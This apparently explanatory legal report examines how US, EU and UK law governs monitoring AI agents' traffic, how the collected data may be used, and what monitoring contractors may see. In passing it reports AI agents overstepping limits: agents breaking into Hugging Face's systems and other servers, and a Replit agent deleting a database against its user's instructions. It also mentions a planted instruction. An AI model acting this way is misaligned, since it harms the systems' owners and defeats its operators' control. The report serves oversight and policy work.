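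### When the listener is an AI tool

Under California's wiretap law, a company's supplier may count either as the company's tool or as a separate eavesdropper. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California dismissed a claim against a firm whose software recorded visitors' activity on a website. The court treated the firm much like a tape recorder belonging to the website, because it recorded the data for the website's owner and the plaintiffs had not alleged that it used the data for itself.

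A federal court reached a different result in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). Callers to the customer-service lines of companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's AI had transcribed and analysed their calls without their consent. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies that used its software. The court refused to dismiss the case because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models. In the court's view, they did not have to show that Google had done so. This early ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not establish that Google had broken the law.

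The coding agent differs from Google's software because the shop addresses its model calls to the developer, which makes the developer a party to them. The ruling would be more relevant if the shop put an AI agent in its live customer chat. A customer would think she was writing to the shop, but her messages would go straight to the developer. A contract that barred the developer from using them for its own purposes would make the developer look more like a tool the shop uses, such as a tape recorder.

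### The monitoring permission in the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can override many of these restrictions. Congress passed it in the same package as the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, a separate law that authorises EINSTEIN. The Sharing Act covers monitoring as well as sharing. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a private entity may monitor its own information system for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It may also monitor another organisation's system with that organisation's written consent. Both permissions cover information on the system or passing through it.

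The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) chapter includes individuals, companies and charities in its definition of private entities. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines "monitor" as acquiring, identifying, scanning or possessing information. That covers both metadata and content, so the shop could decrypt its agent's traffic to look for stolen data even in a state that requires every party's consent.

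Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, writes that the Act's "notwithstanding" wording and its override of state law were critical in reassuring companies that they would not face crippling lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* also bars lawsuits over monitoring that follows the Act, as a later section explains.

The Act lets the shop monitor only to protect a system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. It doesn't authorize monitoring to check whether the engineer works hard enough, though another law may.

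The Act also lets the shop take defensive measures on its own system, such as blocking an upload, but not measures that substantially harm someone else's system or give unauthorised access to it. The Act would therefore not protect the use of the booby-trapped files described earlier, which run code on an attacker's machine.

### Three cases under the threat definition

The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate a consumer term of service or consumer licensing agreement.

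An agent that breaks into a server fits this definition, which doesn't require a human attacker. The threatened system can also belong to someone else, because the Act refers to protecting "an information system" without specifying an owner. OpenAI could therefore have relied on the Act to monitor its own network for its agents' attacks on Hugging Face.

The definition is harder to apply when an agent deletes its operator's data with valid credentials. The deletion harms the availability and integrity of the data, but it may not be an "unauthorized effort". In the Replit case described earlier, the user had reportedly told the agent repeatedly to change nothing, which makes the deletion look unauthorised. If the user had instead asked the agent to tidy the database and it had removed too much, that could be a mistake within an authorised task.

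Someone challenging the monitoring could cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer with valid access to a database had not violated the main US computer crime law by searching it for an improper reason. But the ruling doesn't settle the question, because the test under that law is whether someone exceeded their authorised access, while the test under the Sharing Act is whether there was an unauthorised effort to cause harm. The shop could also argue that a process that gives an agent too much access may be a security vulnerability, since the term includes any process that could help defeat a security control.

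An agent that only breaches a website's terms is normally outside the definition of a threat. Suppose the terms forbid automated visitors and the agent copies a few public prices. If they are consumer terms, the definition excludes a breach of them by itself. The exclusion doesn't mention terms between businesses, but copying public prices would hardly harm the website's security. The agent could meet the definition if it sent so many requests that the website stopped working, since that would affect availability, but a court would still have to decide whether an accidental flood of requests was an "effort" to cause harm.

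The shop has to start monitoring before it knows which of these things will happen. If it is looking for break-ins and data theft, the permission should cover the monitoring even when it finds only a breach of terms. Monitoring only for breaches of consumer terms would not qualify.

### Whether the 2015 Act is in force

The Sharing Act is in force through 11 December 2026. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026.

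| Extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Signed 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Temporary funding bill, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* says the February extension changed only the expiry date, not the definitions. Brown describes that extension as retroactive to 30 September 2025. A company that kept monitoring during the gaps may therefore have gained protection afterwards, but could not have counted on this at the time.

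DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks and utilities are among the industries asking for a longer extension, with protection through 2035. The House has passed a defence bill that would provide it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July. The House bill would also add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity.

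Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the Act's expiry date.

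If the Act lapses again, the shop will have to rely on the Wiretap Act's exceptions and state law. This should make little difference to monitoring its own agent in a state that requires only one party's consent. In California, the shop might need the delivery company's consent to decrypt pricing requests that it could decrypt without that consent while the Act was in force.

### Internet and cloud providers

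The shop's internet provider carries the agent's messages but isn't a party to them. The Wiretap Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own property, which would let it look for traffic attacking its equipment. A general search of customers' messages for agents that had exceeded their tasks would be harder to justify under that exception. The Act also forbids random monitoring by public "wire communication" services, but that term covers only messages containing a human voice.

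The Sharing Act gives an internet provider much broader authority to monitor traffic. The provider's network is its own information system, and its customers' messages are information passing through that system. Read literally, the Act would let the provider scan those messages for cybersecurity threats without asking each customer. Encryption would still hide most of the contents, so it may limit the provider's monitoring more than the law does.

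A cloud provider can read more if it runs the service where the encryption ends. It would usually rely on the customer's consent, which it can get in the contract. The Wiretap Act generally bars both kinds of provider, if they serve the public, from giving outsiders the contents of a message in transit. A provider may disclose the contents with the consent of the sender or a recipient, and it may give the police contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime.

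### Receiving services

A receiving service is usually in the strongest legal position because it is a party to the messages sent to it. Under federal law, the file-sharing site may read the upload without the sender's permission, and Hugging Face could likewise record the requests that OpenAI's agents sent to its systems. A website that also carries private messages between its users isn't necessarily a party to those messages, so it would need the users' consent or another exception to intercept them.

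Messages on public systems have even less protection. The Wiretap Act lets anyone access a communication on a system open to the general public. If US law had applied to the German wiki, the Act would have let outside researchers read the posts OpenAI's agents left there without consent.

A service that suffers a break-in can also invite the authorities to watch. The exception for computer trespassers requires all of the following:

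- The owner or operator of the computer authorises the interception.
- The person intercepting the messages acts with government authority and is lawfully engaged in an investigation.
- That person has reasonable grounds to believe that the messages will be relevant.
- The interception captures only messages to or from the trespasser.

AI agents may make the last condition hard to meet. If an agent breaks in through a shared cloud service, its messages may come from the same address as other customers' messages. Investigators would need something more specific than the address, such as a stolen account or a session identifier, to tell them apart.

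The definition of a trespasser also excludes anyone whom the owner knows to have an existing contract for access to all or part of the computer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer soon after the attack. If it had such a contract, investigators might have lost the trespasser exception once Hugging Face realised that the intruder was OpenAI. They could argue that a customer's contract doesn't authorise an attack, but the exclusion refers to a contract for access to any part of the system. Even without the exception, Hugging Face could still consent to interception as a party to the messages, so losing it would matter mainly for traffic that passed through its computers on the way to someone else.

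### Governments

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict the shop unless the shop is effectively acting for the government. A search normally occurs when officials intrude on something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, such as the contents of a private message. Searches usually require a warrant, but consent is one of the main exceptions.

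The government faced this problem when it introduced EINSTEIN 2, which scans federal agencies' traffic for signatures of known attacks. In *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System to Protect Unclassified Computer Networks* (January 2009), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the system complied with the Fourth Amendment, the Wiretap Act and several other federal laws. Its conclusion depended on agencies consistently using and enforcing log-on banners or user agreements that notified employees of the monitoring.

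The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same result in August, under a new administration, in a second opinion titled *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System*. It also found that the programme did not violate state wiretapping or privacy laws. A banner or agreement can provide consent on behalf of one side of a communication. The Office of Legal Counsel (2009) applied this reasoning to another federal law, which restricts the disclosure of communications, and found that either the sender or the recipient could authorise disclosure by clicking through a banner.

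This reasoning also applies to people who have never seen the banner. According to a Washington Post report quoted by PogoWasRight, the August opinion covered a private citizen who emails a government employee, even at the employee's personal account, provided the employee opened the email at work.

An outsider could object that someone else has given up their privacy. According to the Benton Institute's *DHS Network Monitoring*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that EINSTEIN's monitoring could be an unreasonable search, but thought the government had strong arguments that the programme was constitutional. The opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts.

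Section 663 has since given EINSTEIN a firmer legal basis, but a statute can't override the Constitution, so the consent argument still matters. That argument works fairly well when a private company's agent sends requests to a federal website, because the agency receives them and can agree to monitoring. An agency's own coding agent can't meaningfully accept a login banner, but the agency can consent as the sender, and the employee in charge of the agent can sign the user agreement.

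The government can't rely on this argument to read traffic between the shop and its delivery company, because neither has clicked through a federal banner. Officials could ask one of them to consent, but could not infer consent from an agent having sent the message. Without consent or another exception, they would normally need a court order.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 is stricter by default. It requires member states to forbid anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications on public networks without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. The rule covers traffic data as well as content, so an internet provider can't assume it may freely record metadata. Because the Directive defines a user as a natural person, an AI agent can't be a user or consent for itself. Someone has to identify the people whose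 consent is needed.

This ban does not directly cover everything that happens on a private office network. There the shop would have to consider the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and national laws on employment and communications. Under the GDPR, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Decrypting traffic from the agent's own virtual machine would be easier to justify than decrypting everything the engineer sends.

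Employees also have privacy rights at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect a worker whose employer read his private messages. The court considered whether the employer had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A warning that the shop "may monitor AI agents" might therefore be too vague if the gateway also reads the engineer's personal messages.

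The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes unauthorised interception a crime, but regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept messages on their own systems for listed purposes, including preventing crime, keeping the system working and detecting unauthorised use. The messages must be relevant to the business, and the business must make all reasonable efforts to tell people who use the system that it may intercept messages. UK data protection law also applies.

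The UK rules are easier to apply than the Sharing Act when an agent misuses valid credentials. A British shop could monitor for unauthorised use of its system without deciding whether the agent's deletion of a database was an "effort" to cause harm. The shop would not need the customer's consent to intercept her emailed complaint for that purpose, but it would have to warn the engineer, because a notice that only the agent reads would not inform anyone.

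## What the collected data may be used for

Lawful monitoring usually collects more than the data it was set up to find. Suppose the shop decrypts its coding agent's traffic to look for stolen data. The log will contain the forty-megabyte upload, a customer's complaint, the engineer's remarks to the agent and the code for a same-day delivery service that the shop hasn't announced. The police, the engineer's manager, an AI developer and a rival shop might each want to read the log.

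A purpose limit is a legal rule that restricts the use of data to the purpose for which someone collected it, plus any others that the rule allows. A complete one has four parts. The shop could write one for its own log like this:

1. **Purpose:** the shop keeps the log to find break-ins and data theft.
2. **Further uses:** it may also use the log to repair faults.
3. **Sharing and retention:** only the two people in charge of security may read the log, and they delete each entry after 90 days.
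4. **Penalty:** anyone who uses the log for something else loses access to it and may lose their job.

The purpose has to be specific. If a shop wrote that it keeps the log of its AI agents' traffic "for business purposes", almost any use would fit, and few uses could be penalised.

### Three legal texts compared

Under Section 663 of the U.S. Code, the statute behind EINSTEIN, DHS may keep, use and disclose what it collects "only to protect information and information systems from cybersecurity risks", with no exception for serious crimes. Those systems needn't be federal, so DHS may use an attacker's address found in federal traffic to warn a private company. But DHS may keep the data only as long as is reasonably necessary to protect federal agencies, so it might have to delete an address that companies still find useful.

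The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators" that companies give the government voluntarily. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of an attacker's server or a description of stolen data. If the shop reported its upload, it could send the destination, the script and the words "a list of customers' names and addresses", but it would rarely need to send the list. Under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, federal agencies may use indicators "solely" for these purposes:

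- protecting systems and data from cybersecurity threats and security vulnerabilities;
- identifying a threat, its source or a vulnerability;
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm;
- responding to or prosecuting a serious threat to a child;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from those threats of death, injury or economic harm, as well as certain kinds of fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

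A separate clause forbids federal agencies from using indicators for any other purpose. State and local governments that receive indicators may use them for the same purposes.

The EU's GDPR has no fixed list. It applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation must collect such data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation considers five factors:

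- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- how sensitive the data are;
- what the new use could do to the person;
- what safeguards exist, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Suppose a European shop has kept its engineer's prompts for security reasons. Using them to correct the agent's settings after a leak is probably compatible with that purpose, because it is closely linked to security and has little effect on the engineer. Using them to rank engineers by speed probably isn't, because it has no such link and could affect their pay. No single factor is decisive, and lawyers could disagree about the cases in between. The shop doesn't need to assess compatibility if the person consents, or if a law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect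 certain public interests, such as preventing crime.

| | Section 663 | Sharing Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | DHS | Governments that receive indicators | Most organisations that handle personal data |
| Purpose | Protecting information and systems | Cybersecurity | Any legitimate purpose the organisation specifies |
| Further uses | None | The listed threats and crimes | Compatible uses, or those based on consent or certain laws |
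| Sharing | For the same purpose only | Automatic sharing among several federal agencies | Needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose |
| Retention | As long as reasonably necessary to protect agencies | Guidelines must set specific limits | As long as the purpose requires |
| Penalty | None in the section | Sanctions for federal staff who knowingly and wilfully break the rules | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation |

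Section 663 also has conditions for private firms, which the next section covers. None of the three texts specifies how many days data may be kept. Only the GDPR sets fines for misuse, though DHS staff who misused EINSTEIN data could still face discipline or prosecution under other laws.

### Limits in the bills on AI agents

The 2026 bills on AI agents do more to obtain information than to limit its use. Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department share developers' reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement "where appropriate", according to a press release reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This is much looser than the Sharing Act's list, although the bill includes protections for sensitive and classified information.

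ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, which covers the AI INSIGHT Act, mentions no limit on how else organisations could use their records of agents' activity. Sabin, who covers the Stop Rogue AI Act, doesn't mention one either.

The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill mainly about opening large online platforms to competition from agents, comes closest to limiting what collected data may be used for. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), the bill would require agents to protect users' data and would restrict commercial use of it "beyond what's strictly necessary". This might stop an agent's provider from selling the engineer's prompts, but the summary describes no limit for a government or employer that monitors the agent.

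A bill on agent incidents could limit the use of agent data by copying a list of permitted uses that Congress has already adopted for the reports companies make to CISA about cyberattacks. That list is in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* and starts almost exactly like the Sharing Act's list.

### Testing five further uses

Different texts apply depending on how the shop's traffic is recorded or shared. If DHS's sensors record it because the agent looked up import duties on a federal website, section 663 applies. If the shop gives DHS an indicator, the Sharing Act applies. If the shop is European and keeps the log itself, it has to follow the GDPR.

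| Further use | Section 663 | Sharing Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting an unrelated crime | No | Only if the crime is on the list | Unclear: depends on the crime and national law |
| Penalising the operator | Probably not | No for lawful activity; unclear for unlawful activity | Yes, if the operator broke the GDPR |
| Disciplining an employee | Unclear for a security breach; otherwise no | Unclear for a security breach; otherwise no | Unclear: depends on the misconduct and the warning given |
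| Training an AI model | Unclear for an attack detector; no for a general model | Unclear for an attack detector; no for a general model | Unclear: depends on the model and the safeguards |
| Learning a competitor's plans | No | No | Mostly outside the GDPR |

The log might reveal an unrelated crime, such as a customer mentioning in an email that he resells goods without paying tax. Section 663 rules out using the email to prosecute him, because that would not protect any computer, and tax evasion isn't on the Sharing Act's list. The list does cover fraud committed by paying with stolen card numbers.

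The email shouldn't reach the government as part of an indicator, since nobody needs it to describe the upload. But the shop could report the customer to the police separately, because the Sharing Act does not restrict otherwise lawful reports of suspected crime. The GDPR's introductory text also treats reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest. Handing over the whole log in case it contained evidence of a crime would be much harder to justify.

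**Discipline.** If the engineer told the agent to copy the customer list to her own account, the shop would probably want to dismiss her. The Sharing Act's permission to monitor, in section 1503 of the U.S. Code, doesn't authorise other uses of what the monitoring finds. It doesn't ban them either, so the shop could still rely on another law or its staff policy.

The government is more restricted, because the Act forbids it to use indicators for purposes that aren't listed. If a federal employee had taken the data, her agency could argue that dismissing her protected its systems. It couldn't make that argument about an employee whose prompts showed only that she was looking for another job.

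Under the GDPR, using the data to dismiss the engineer for data theft would be fairly close to the original security purpose, but using it to dismiss her for slow work would not. In either case, the shop would also have to follow employment law and the rules on warning staff about monitoring.

Training a model to detect data theft has a security purpose, and section 663 requires DHS to test detection methods that go beyond signatures. Training a general coding model has no such purpose, even if the model would occasionally write safer code. Retention is a harder issue because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so a copy of the customer's complaint may remain in the model after the log is deleted. Under both US texts, it is unclear whether DHS would still be "retaining" the complaint.

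The provision on cybersecurity AI in the House defence bill, which MeriTalk describes, might help separate the detector from the general model. In Europe, the shop could reduce the risk by removing names first, but code and complaints often contain other details that identify people.

**A competitor's plans.** The unannounced delivery service is a trade secret, and the GDPR doesn't protect it, because a business plan usually isn't personal data. The US texts are more useful to the shop, because sharing an indicator with the government doesn't waive trade-secret protection, and the shop can mark the indicator as its proprietary information. Under another part of the U.S. Code, the Act also doesn't abolish anyone's trade-secret rights.

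Competing companies may exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. Two online shops could therefore warn each other about the package with the planted instruction. The shops would have to leave out prices, customer lists and future business plans, which the exemption doesn't cover.

### The bar on regulatory use

Companies are less likely to report a security problem if the report could lead to a fine. The Sharing Act therefore forbids federal, state and local governments to use indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. This ban also covers what a company does to comply with mandatory standards. An agency with authority over cybersecurity may still use indicators when it develops or implements its rules. If ten companies reported the same weakness, the agency could draft a rule about it but could not use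 their reports to fine them for something that was legal at the time.

The word "lawful" leaves room for dispute. Suppose the shop had promised customers that it encrypted their data, and its indicator revealed that it didn't. A regulator could argue that a deceptive promise isn't a lawful activity. The shop could reply that the regulator still needs a purpose on the list, and punishing a broken promise isn't one. The regulator might then say that penalizing bad security is itself a cybersecurity purpose. The statute's wording supports both sides to some extent.

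The bar also protects only the indicator that the shop shared, so a regulator can still investigate the shop over the same event. For example, a regulator that learned of the leak from a customer could demand the shop's firewall log under its own powers, because the Act does not affect legally compelled disclosures.

Federal News Network quotes a July letter in which several business associations said that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with industry, would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapsed. The associations represent companies that benefit from the Act's protections, so their letter is weak evidence of how much less those companies would share without them.

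The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in November, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board would have no regulatory or enforcement power and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. A company might speak more openly to such a board than to a prosecutor.

The GDPR takes the opposite approach. A European shop must normally tell its data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The same authority can fine the shop for poor security, which gives it a reason to prevent leaks but also to describe them cautiously. The incidents of 2026 don't establish which approach works better. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, but no public evidence shows that fear of a fine caused the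 delay.

### Keeping to the limits

A purpose limit is hard to enforce once many people hold copies of the data, so the most reliable protection is to remove personal information before sharing. The Sharing Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, gives companies two ways to do this. They can review each indicator and remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat, or use software that removes it.

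Both duties cover only information the company knows to be personal when it shares the indicator. That works well enough for an attacker's address but less well for agent traffic, because one model call can contain dozens of files that nobody at the shop has read. The attack can also be inside the personal material, as when a customer's email contains a planted instruction. Software that deletes the whole email to protect the customer would also delete the instruction, which is the useful indicator. The shop would need to extract the sentence containing the instruction and leave out the customer's name and address.

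DHS has less opportunity to check the data after it arrives. The Act requires DHS to pass indicators to other federal agencies automatically and in real time. Privacy controls may delay this only if the heads of all the agencies involved agree to them, and the controls must operate before any agency keeps or uses the data. Real-time sharing is meant to prevent slow warnings, and an attacker's address does lose value within hours. But a person's name left in the data by mistake can reach several agencies before anyone notices.

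The Act also requires guidelines for handling the mistakes that remain. Agencies must promptly destroy personal information that they know isn't directly related to a permitted use, and must notify others when information they received turns out not to be an indicator. They must review the guidelines at least every two years.

Restricted queries are useful when an organisation needs to keep data that most of its staff shouldn't browse. For example, an analyst at a shop might have to name an open incident before searching the log, and the system might return only entries from the day of the incident. Searching for an engineer's name would need a second person's approval.

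The debate over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act offers a comparison. Section 702 allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which also brings in messages from Americans that the FBI can search later. The law expired in June 2026, although existing court orders let collection continue until March 2027. A renewal bill that the House passed in April would tighten the rules for those searches in three ways, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*:

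- FBI lawyers, and no longer supervisors, would approve searches for an American's information.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would review every such search each month.
- Anyone who knowingly broke the search rules could face criminal penalties.

The Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking up the bill. The monthly review may be the most useful idea to copy for agent logs. It depends on an access log, which records who searched for what and when. An access log deters misuse only if someone reads it, and logs can go unread, as Anthropic's records of its models' break-ins did.

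Deletion dates limit the damage from every other failure, because nobody can misuse data that no longer exists. But the shop can't investigate with deleted data either, and some of the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden for about three months. As a compromise, the shop might delete decrypted messages after two weeks and keep addresses, times and volumes for six months. If it discovered an incident late, it could still trace the upload to a session, although it might no longer be able to tell what the file contained. It would also have to delete backups on the same schedule.

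### What official auditors found

Outside audits are especially important under the Sharing Act because the public can't check for itself. The Act exempts indicators from freedom-of-information requests and gives agencies no discretion to release them, so a customer whose details reached DHS by mistake would probably never find out.

The Act therefore requires the inspectors general of the main agencies involved to report jointly to Congress every two years. Their reports have mostly judged the agencies' policies and procedures adequate. GAO similarly found in 2018 that agencies had met the Act's requirements for protecting privacy when sharing threat information. These results are encouraging, but an agency with a good written policy for removing names can still miss some.

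The inspectors general have found more problems with how well sharing works. In 2024, the DHS inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major contributor had stopped taking part. The privacy rules were therefore tested on less data than Congress expected, though the fall doesn't suggest that anyone misused the data. A system that received logs from millions of AI agents would be a much harder test of those rules.

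### Whether security data becomes general surveillance

Civil-liberties critics object that the Sharing Act's exceptions are too broad. In 2015 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called it "a surveillance bill by another name". The police normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of someone's private messages. But under the Act, a company can volunteer information it found while monitoring for attacks. Several agencies receive it automatically, and prosecutors can then use it in a fraud case, all without the consent of the customer whose message is in the data.

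The objection is stronger for agent traffic. An ordinary indicator might be an address or a piece of malicious code, but the record of an agent's session can include the emails, medical questions and business plans that people give agents to work on. If companies started to treat whole sessions as indicators, a list of exceptions written for attackers' addresses would apply to people's private information.

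Defenders of the exceptions argue that investigators must be able to act on serious threats they come across. Suppose a DHS analyst is examining an indicator and finds a message in which someone plans to attack a school the next day. Few people would want her to ignore it just because she was supposed to be looking for malware. The Sharing Act allows her to respond to the threat. Section 663 has no such exception, so if the same message turned up in EINSTEIN data, she would have to find authority in another law, and the narrow limit on use could lead to deaths.

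The Sharing Act also has some protection against being used for mass collection. Agencies can't require companies to provide information under it, and they can't make a federal contract or grant conditional on a company sharing indicators. They may use shared information to respond to threats of death, injury or economic harm only if those threats are "specific". Other provisions of the Act repeat that it gives agencies no authority to keep or use shared information for purposes it doesn't permit.

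The reply is persuasive for threats to life and to children, but much less so for fraud and trade secrets, where investigators usually have time to ask a judge. It also justifies acting on something an analyst happens to find, which is different from searching the whole collection for evidence of listed crimes. The Sharing Act's list doesn't distinguish between the two. For much the same reason, reform groups want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data under Section 702. The comparison isn't exact, since Section 702 involves deliberately collecting people's communications, while the Sharing Act relies on what companies volunteer.

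A law on agent traffic could make the distinction explicit. Analysts could report a specific threat to life as soon as they saw it, but would need a court order to search stored sessions for evidence of crimes unrelated to the incident. Investigators would miss some fraud cases they could have found by searching freely, but the engineer could let an agent read her email without opening it to every fraud investigation.

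## What contractors who run the monitoring may see and do

The shop will probably hire a contractor to watch its agents, because nobody there can read alerts overnight. Unlike the shop, the contractor would have other clients and perhaps products of its own to improve.

Governments use contractors for similar reasons. Internet providers do EINSTEIN's blocking because they already carry the traffic. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* describes another programme in which providers used signatures from the NSA to filter the traffic of fifteen defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin. The NSA said it would not directly monitor the contractors' networks, but some Justice Department officials worried that the programme would break privacy laws.

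Security firms have detection software and trained analysts, and companies also bring in outsiders after an incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its main findings about the July attack. METR and Redwood Research separately examined how the agents had behaved.

### The conditions in section 663

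Section 663 of the U.S. Code sets two conditions for private firms that help DHS run EINSTEIN. A firm may disclose agency traffic only to DHS or to the agency that supplied it. The firm may use the traffic only to protect federal agencies' information and systems from cybersecurity risks, to administer its contract, or "as part of another contract with the Secretary" of Homeland Security.

The disclosure rule has no exception for consent. Suppose a firm monitoring the benefits agency's traffic finds part of the applicants' file in it. The firm can tell DHS or the benefits agency, but it can't give the traffic to the applicants' lawyer, even if every applicant agrees. If a second agency is also in danger, DHS has to pass the evidence on to that agency.

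The limit on use is stricter for contractors than for DHS, which may also use what it collects to protect private systems. If an internet provider learned an attacker's address only from federal traffic, a literal reading would forbid it to block that address for the shop, which is also its customer. The provider would have to wait for DHS to share the address. The limit stops providers from using their government work for commercial gain, but it could also delay protection for everyone else.

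The phrase about "another contract" is vague. DHS could presumably use it to let a firm test a new detector on old traffic, but probably not to let one train a general coding model, since DHS itself can't use the data for that.

Under a further clause, the firms' protection from lawsuits, which the next section explains, does not authorise an internet provider to break an agreement with a customer unless the customer consents. If a provider had promised the shop never to read its messages, that protection would not permit it to read the agent's requests to a federal website. The clause doesn't mention security firms or cloud companies, which make similar promises.

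Section 663 does not require a firm to report a breach, and its limit on retention refers only to information that DHS accesses. DHS would have to use the contract to require the firm to report breaches and to limit what it retains. Both terms are needed because information about threats could include personal information, as CISA (2019) acknowledges in its privacy assessment of the system.

### Other rules for contractors

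The Privacy Act of 1974 applies when a contractor runs a "system of records" for a federal agency, meaning a collection from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. The agency must make the contractor follow the Act, and the contractor's staff can face the same criminal penalties as federal employees. But if analysts search a traffic log only by time, session number or destination, the log may not be a system of records, even if it contains many people's names.

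Federal procurement rules fill some of the gaps. They restrict conflicts of interest, and agencies can add clauses on security, staff and deletion. Under a clause that DHS adopted in 2023, contractors handling sensitive information must report incidents involving personal information within one hour of discovery, and other incidents within eight. They must also return or destroy the sensitive information at the end of the contract.

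Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf is a processor. The processor must have a written contract and follow its client's documented instructions. It must keep the data secure, get permission before using subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends. A European shop's monitoring contractor would have all these duties by law, while a small American shop would have to negotiate most of them into its contract.

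The 2026 bills on AI agents add little about monitoring contractors. Sabin mentions a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. That could help the shop choose an agent, but Sabin's description doesn't cover firms that monitor agents.

The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that would cover companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI, if they or the developer of their model had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report how they vet staff and control access, and recertify this at least every 90 days. They would also have to report incidents such as theft or unauthorised access, and do so within 72 hours if national security were at acute risk. A large AI company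 hired to monitor military networks might be covered, but the bill as described would not limit what it did with the traffic. In the House, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed voluntary guidance on similar risks from contractors' staff.

### Following one alert

None of these rules specifies what an analyst may see when an alert arrives, so the shop's contract has to. For the forty-megabyte upload, it could divide the record like this:

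| Field | When the alert arrives | After the shop approves |
|---|---|---|
| Time, size, session identifier | Visible | Visible |
| Destination | Site's name | Full web address |
| Engineer's name | A code, such as U-07 | The same code |
| Engineer's request and agent's commands | Hidden | Visible for that session only |
| Uploaded file | Hidden | Column headings and number of rows |
| Passwords and access keys | Hidden | Hidden |

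The contractor would then handle the alert in these steps:

1. The analyst sees an unfamiliar destination and a large upload, and blocks further traffic to the site. This doesn't require reading any content.
2. She asks to see the content, giving an incident number and a reason.
3. The shop's owner approves the request. The engineer shouldn't decide, because her agent is under investigation, and neither should the analyst's manager, who works for the company asking for access.
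4. The system opens that one session for four hours. The analyst reads it on the shop's own server and can't download a copy.
5. An access log records who approved the request, who looked, which fields they opened and when. The contractor can't edit this log, and the owner reads it every month.
6. Within 30 days of the incident closing, the contractor destroys its copy of the alert and the analyst's notes, including backups, and confirms this in writing. The shop keeps any evidence it needs.

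The shop also needs a rule for when the owner is unavailable, because attacks can spread outside working hours, as the one on Hugging Face did over a weekend. The rule might let two analysts acting together open a session for an hour, with the owner reviewing their reasons the next day.

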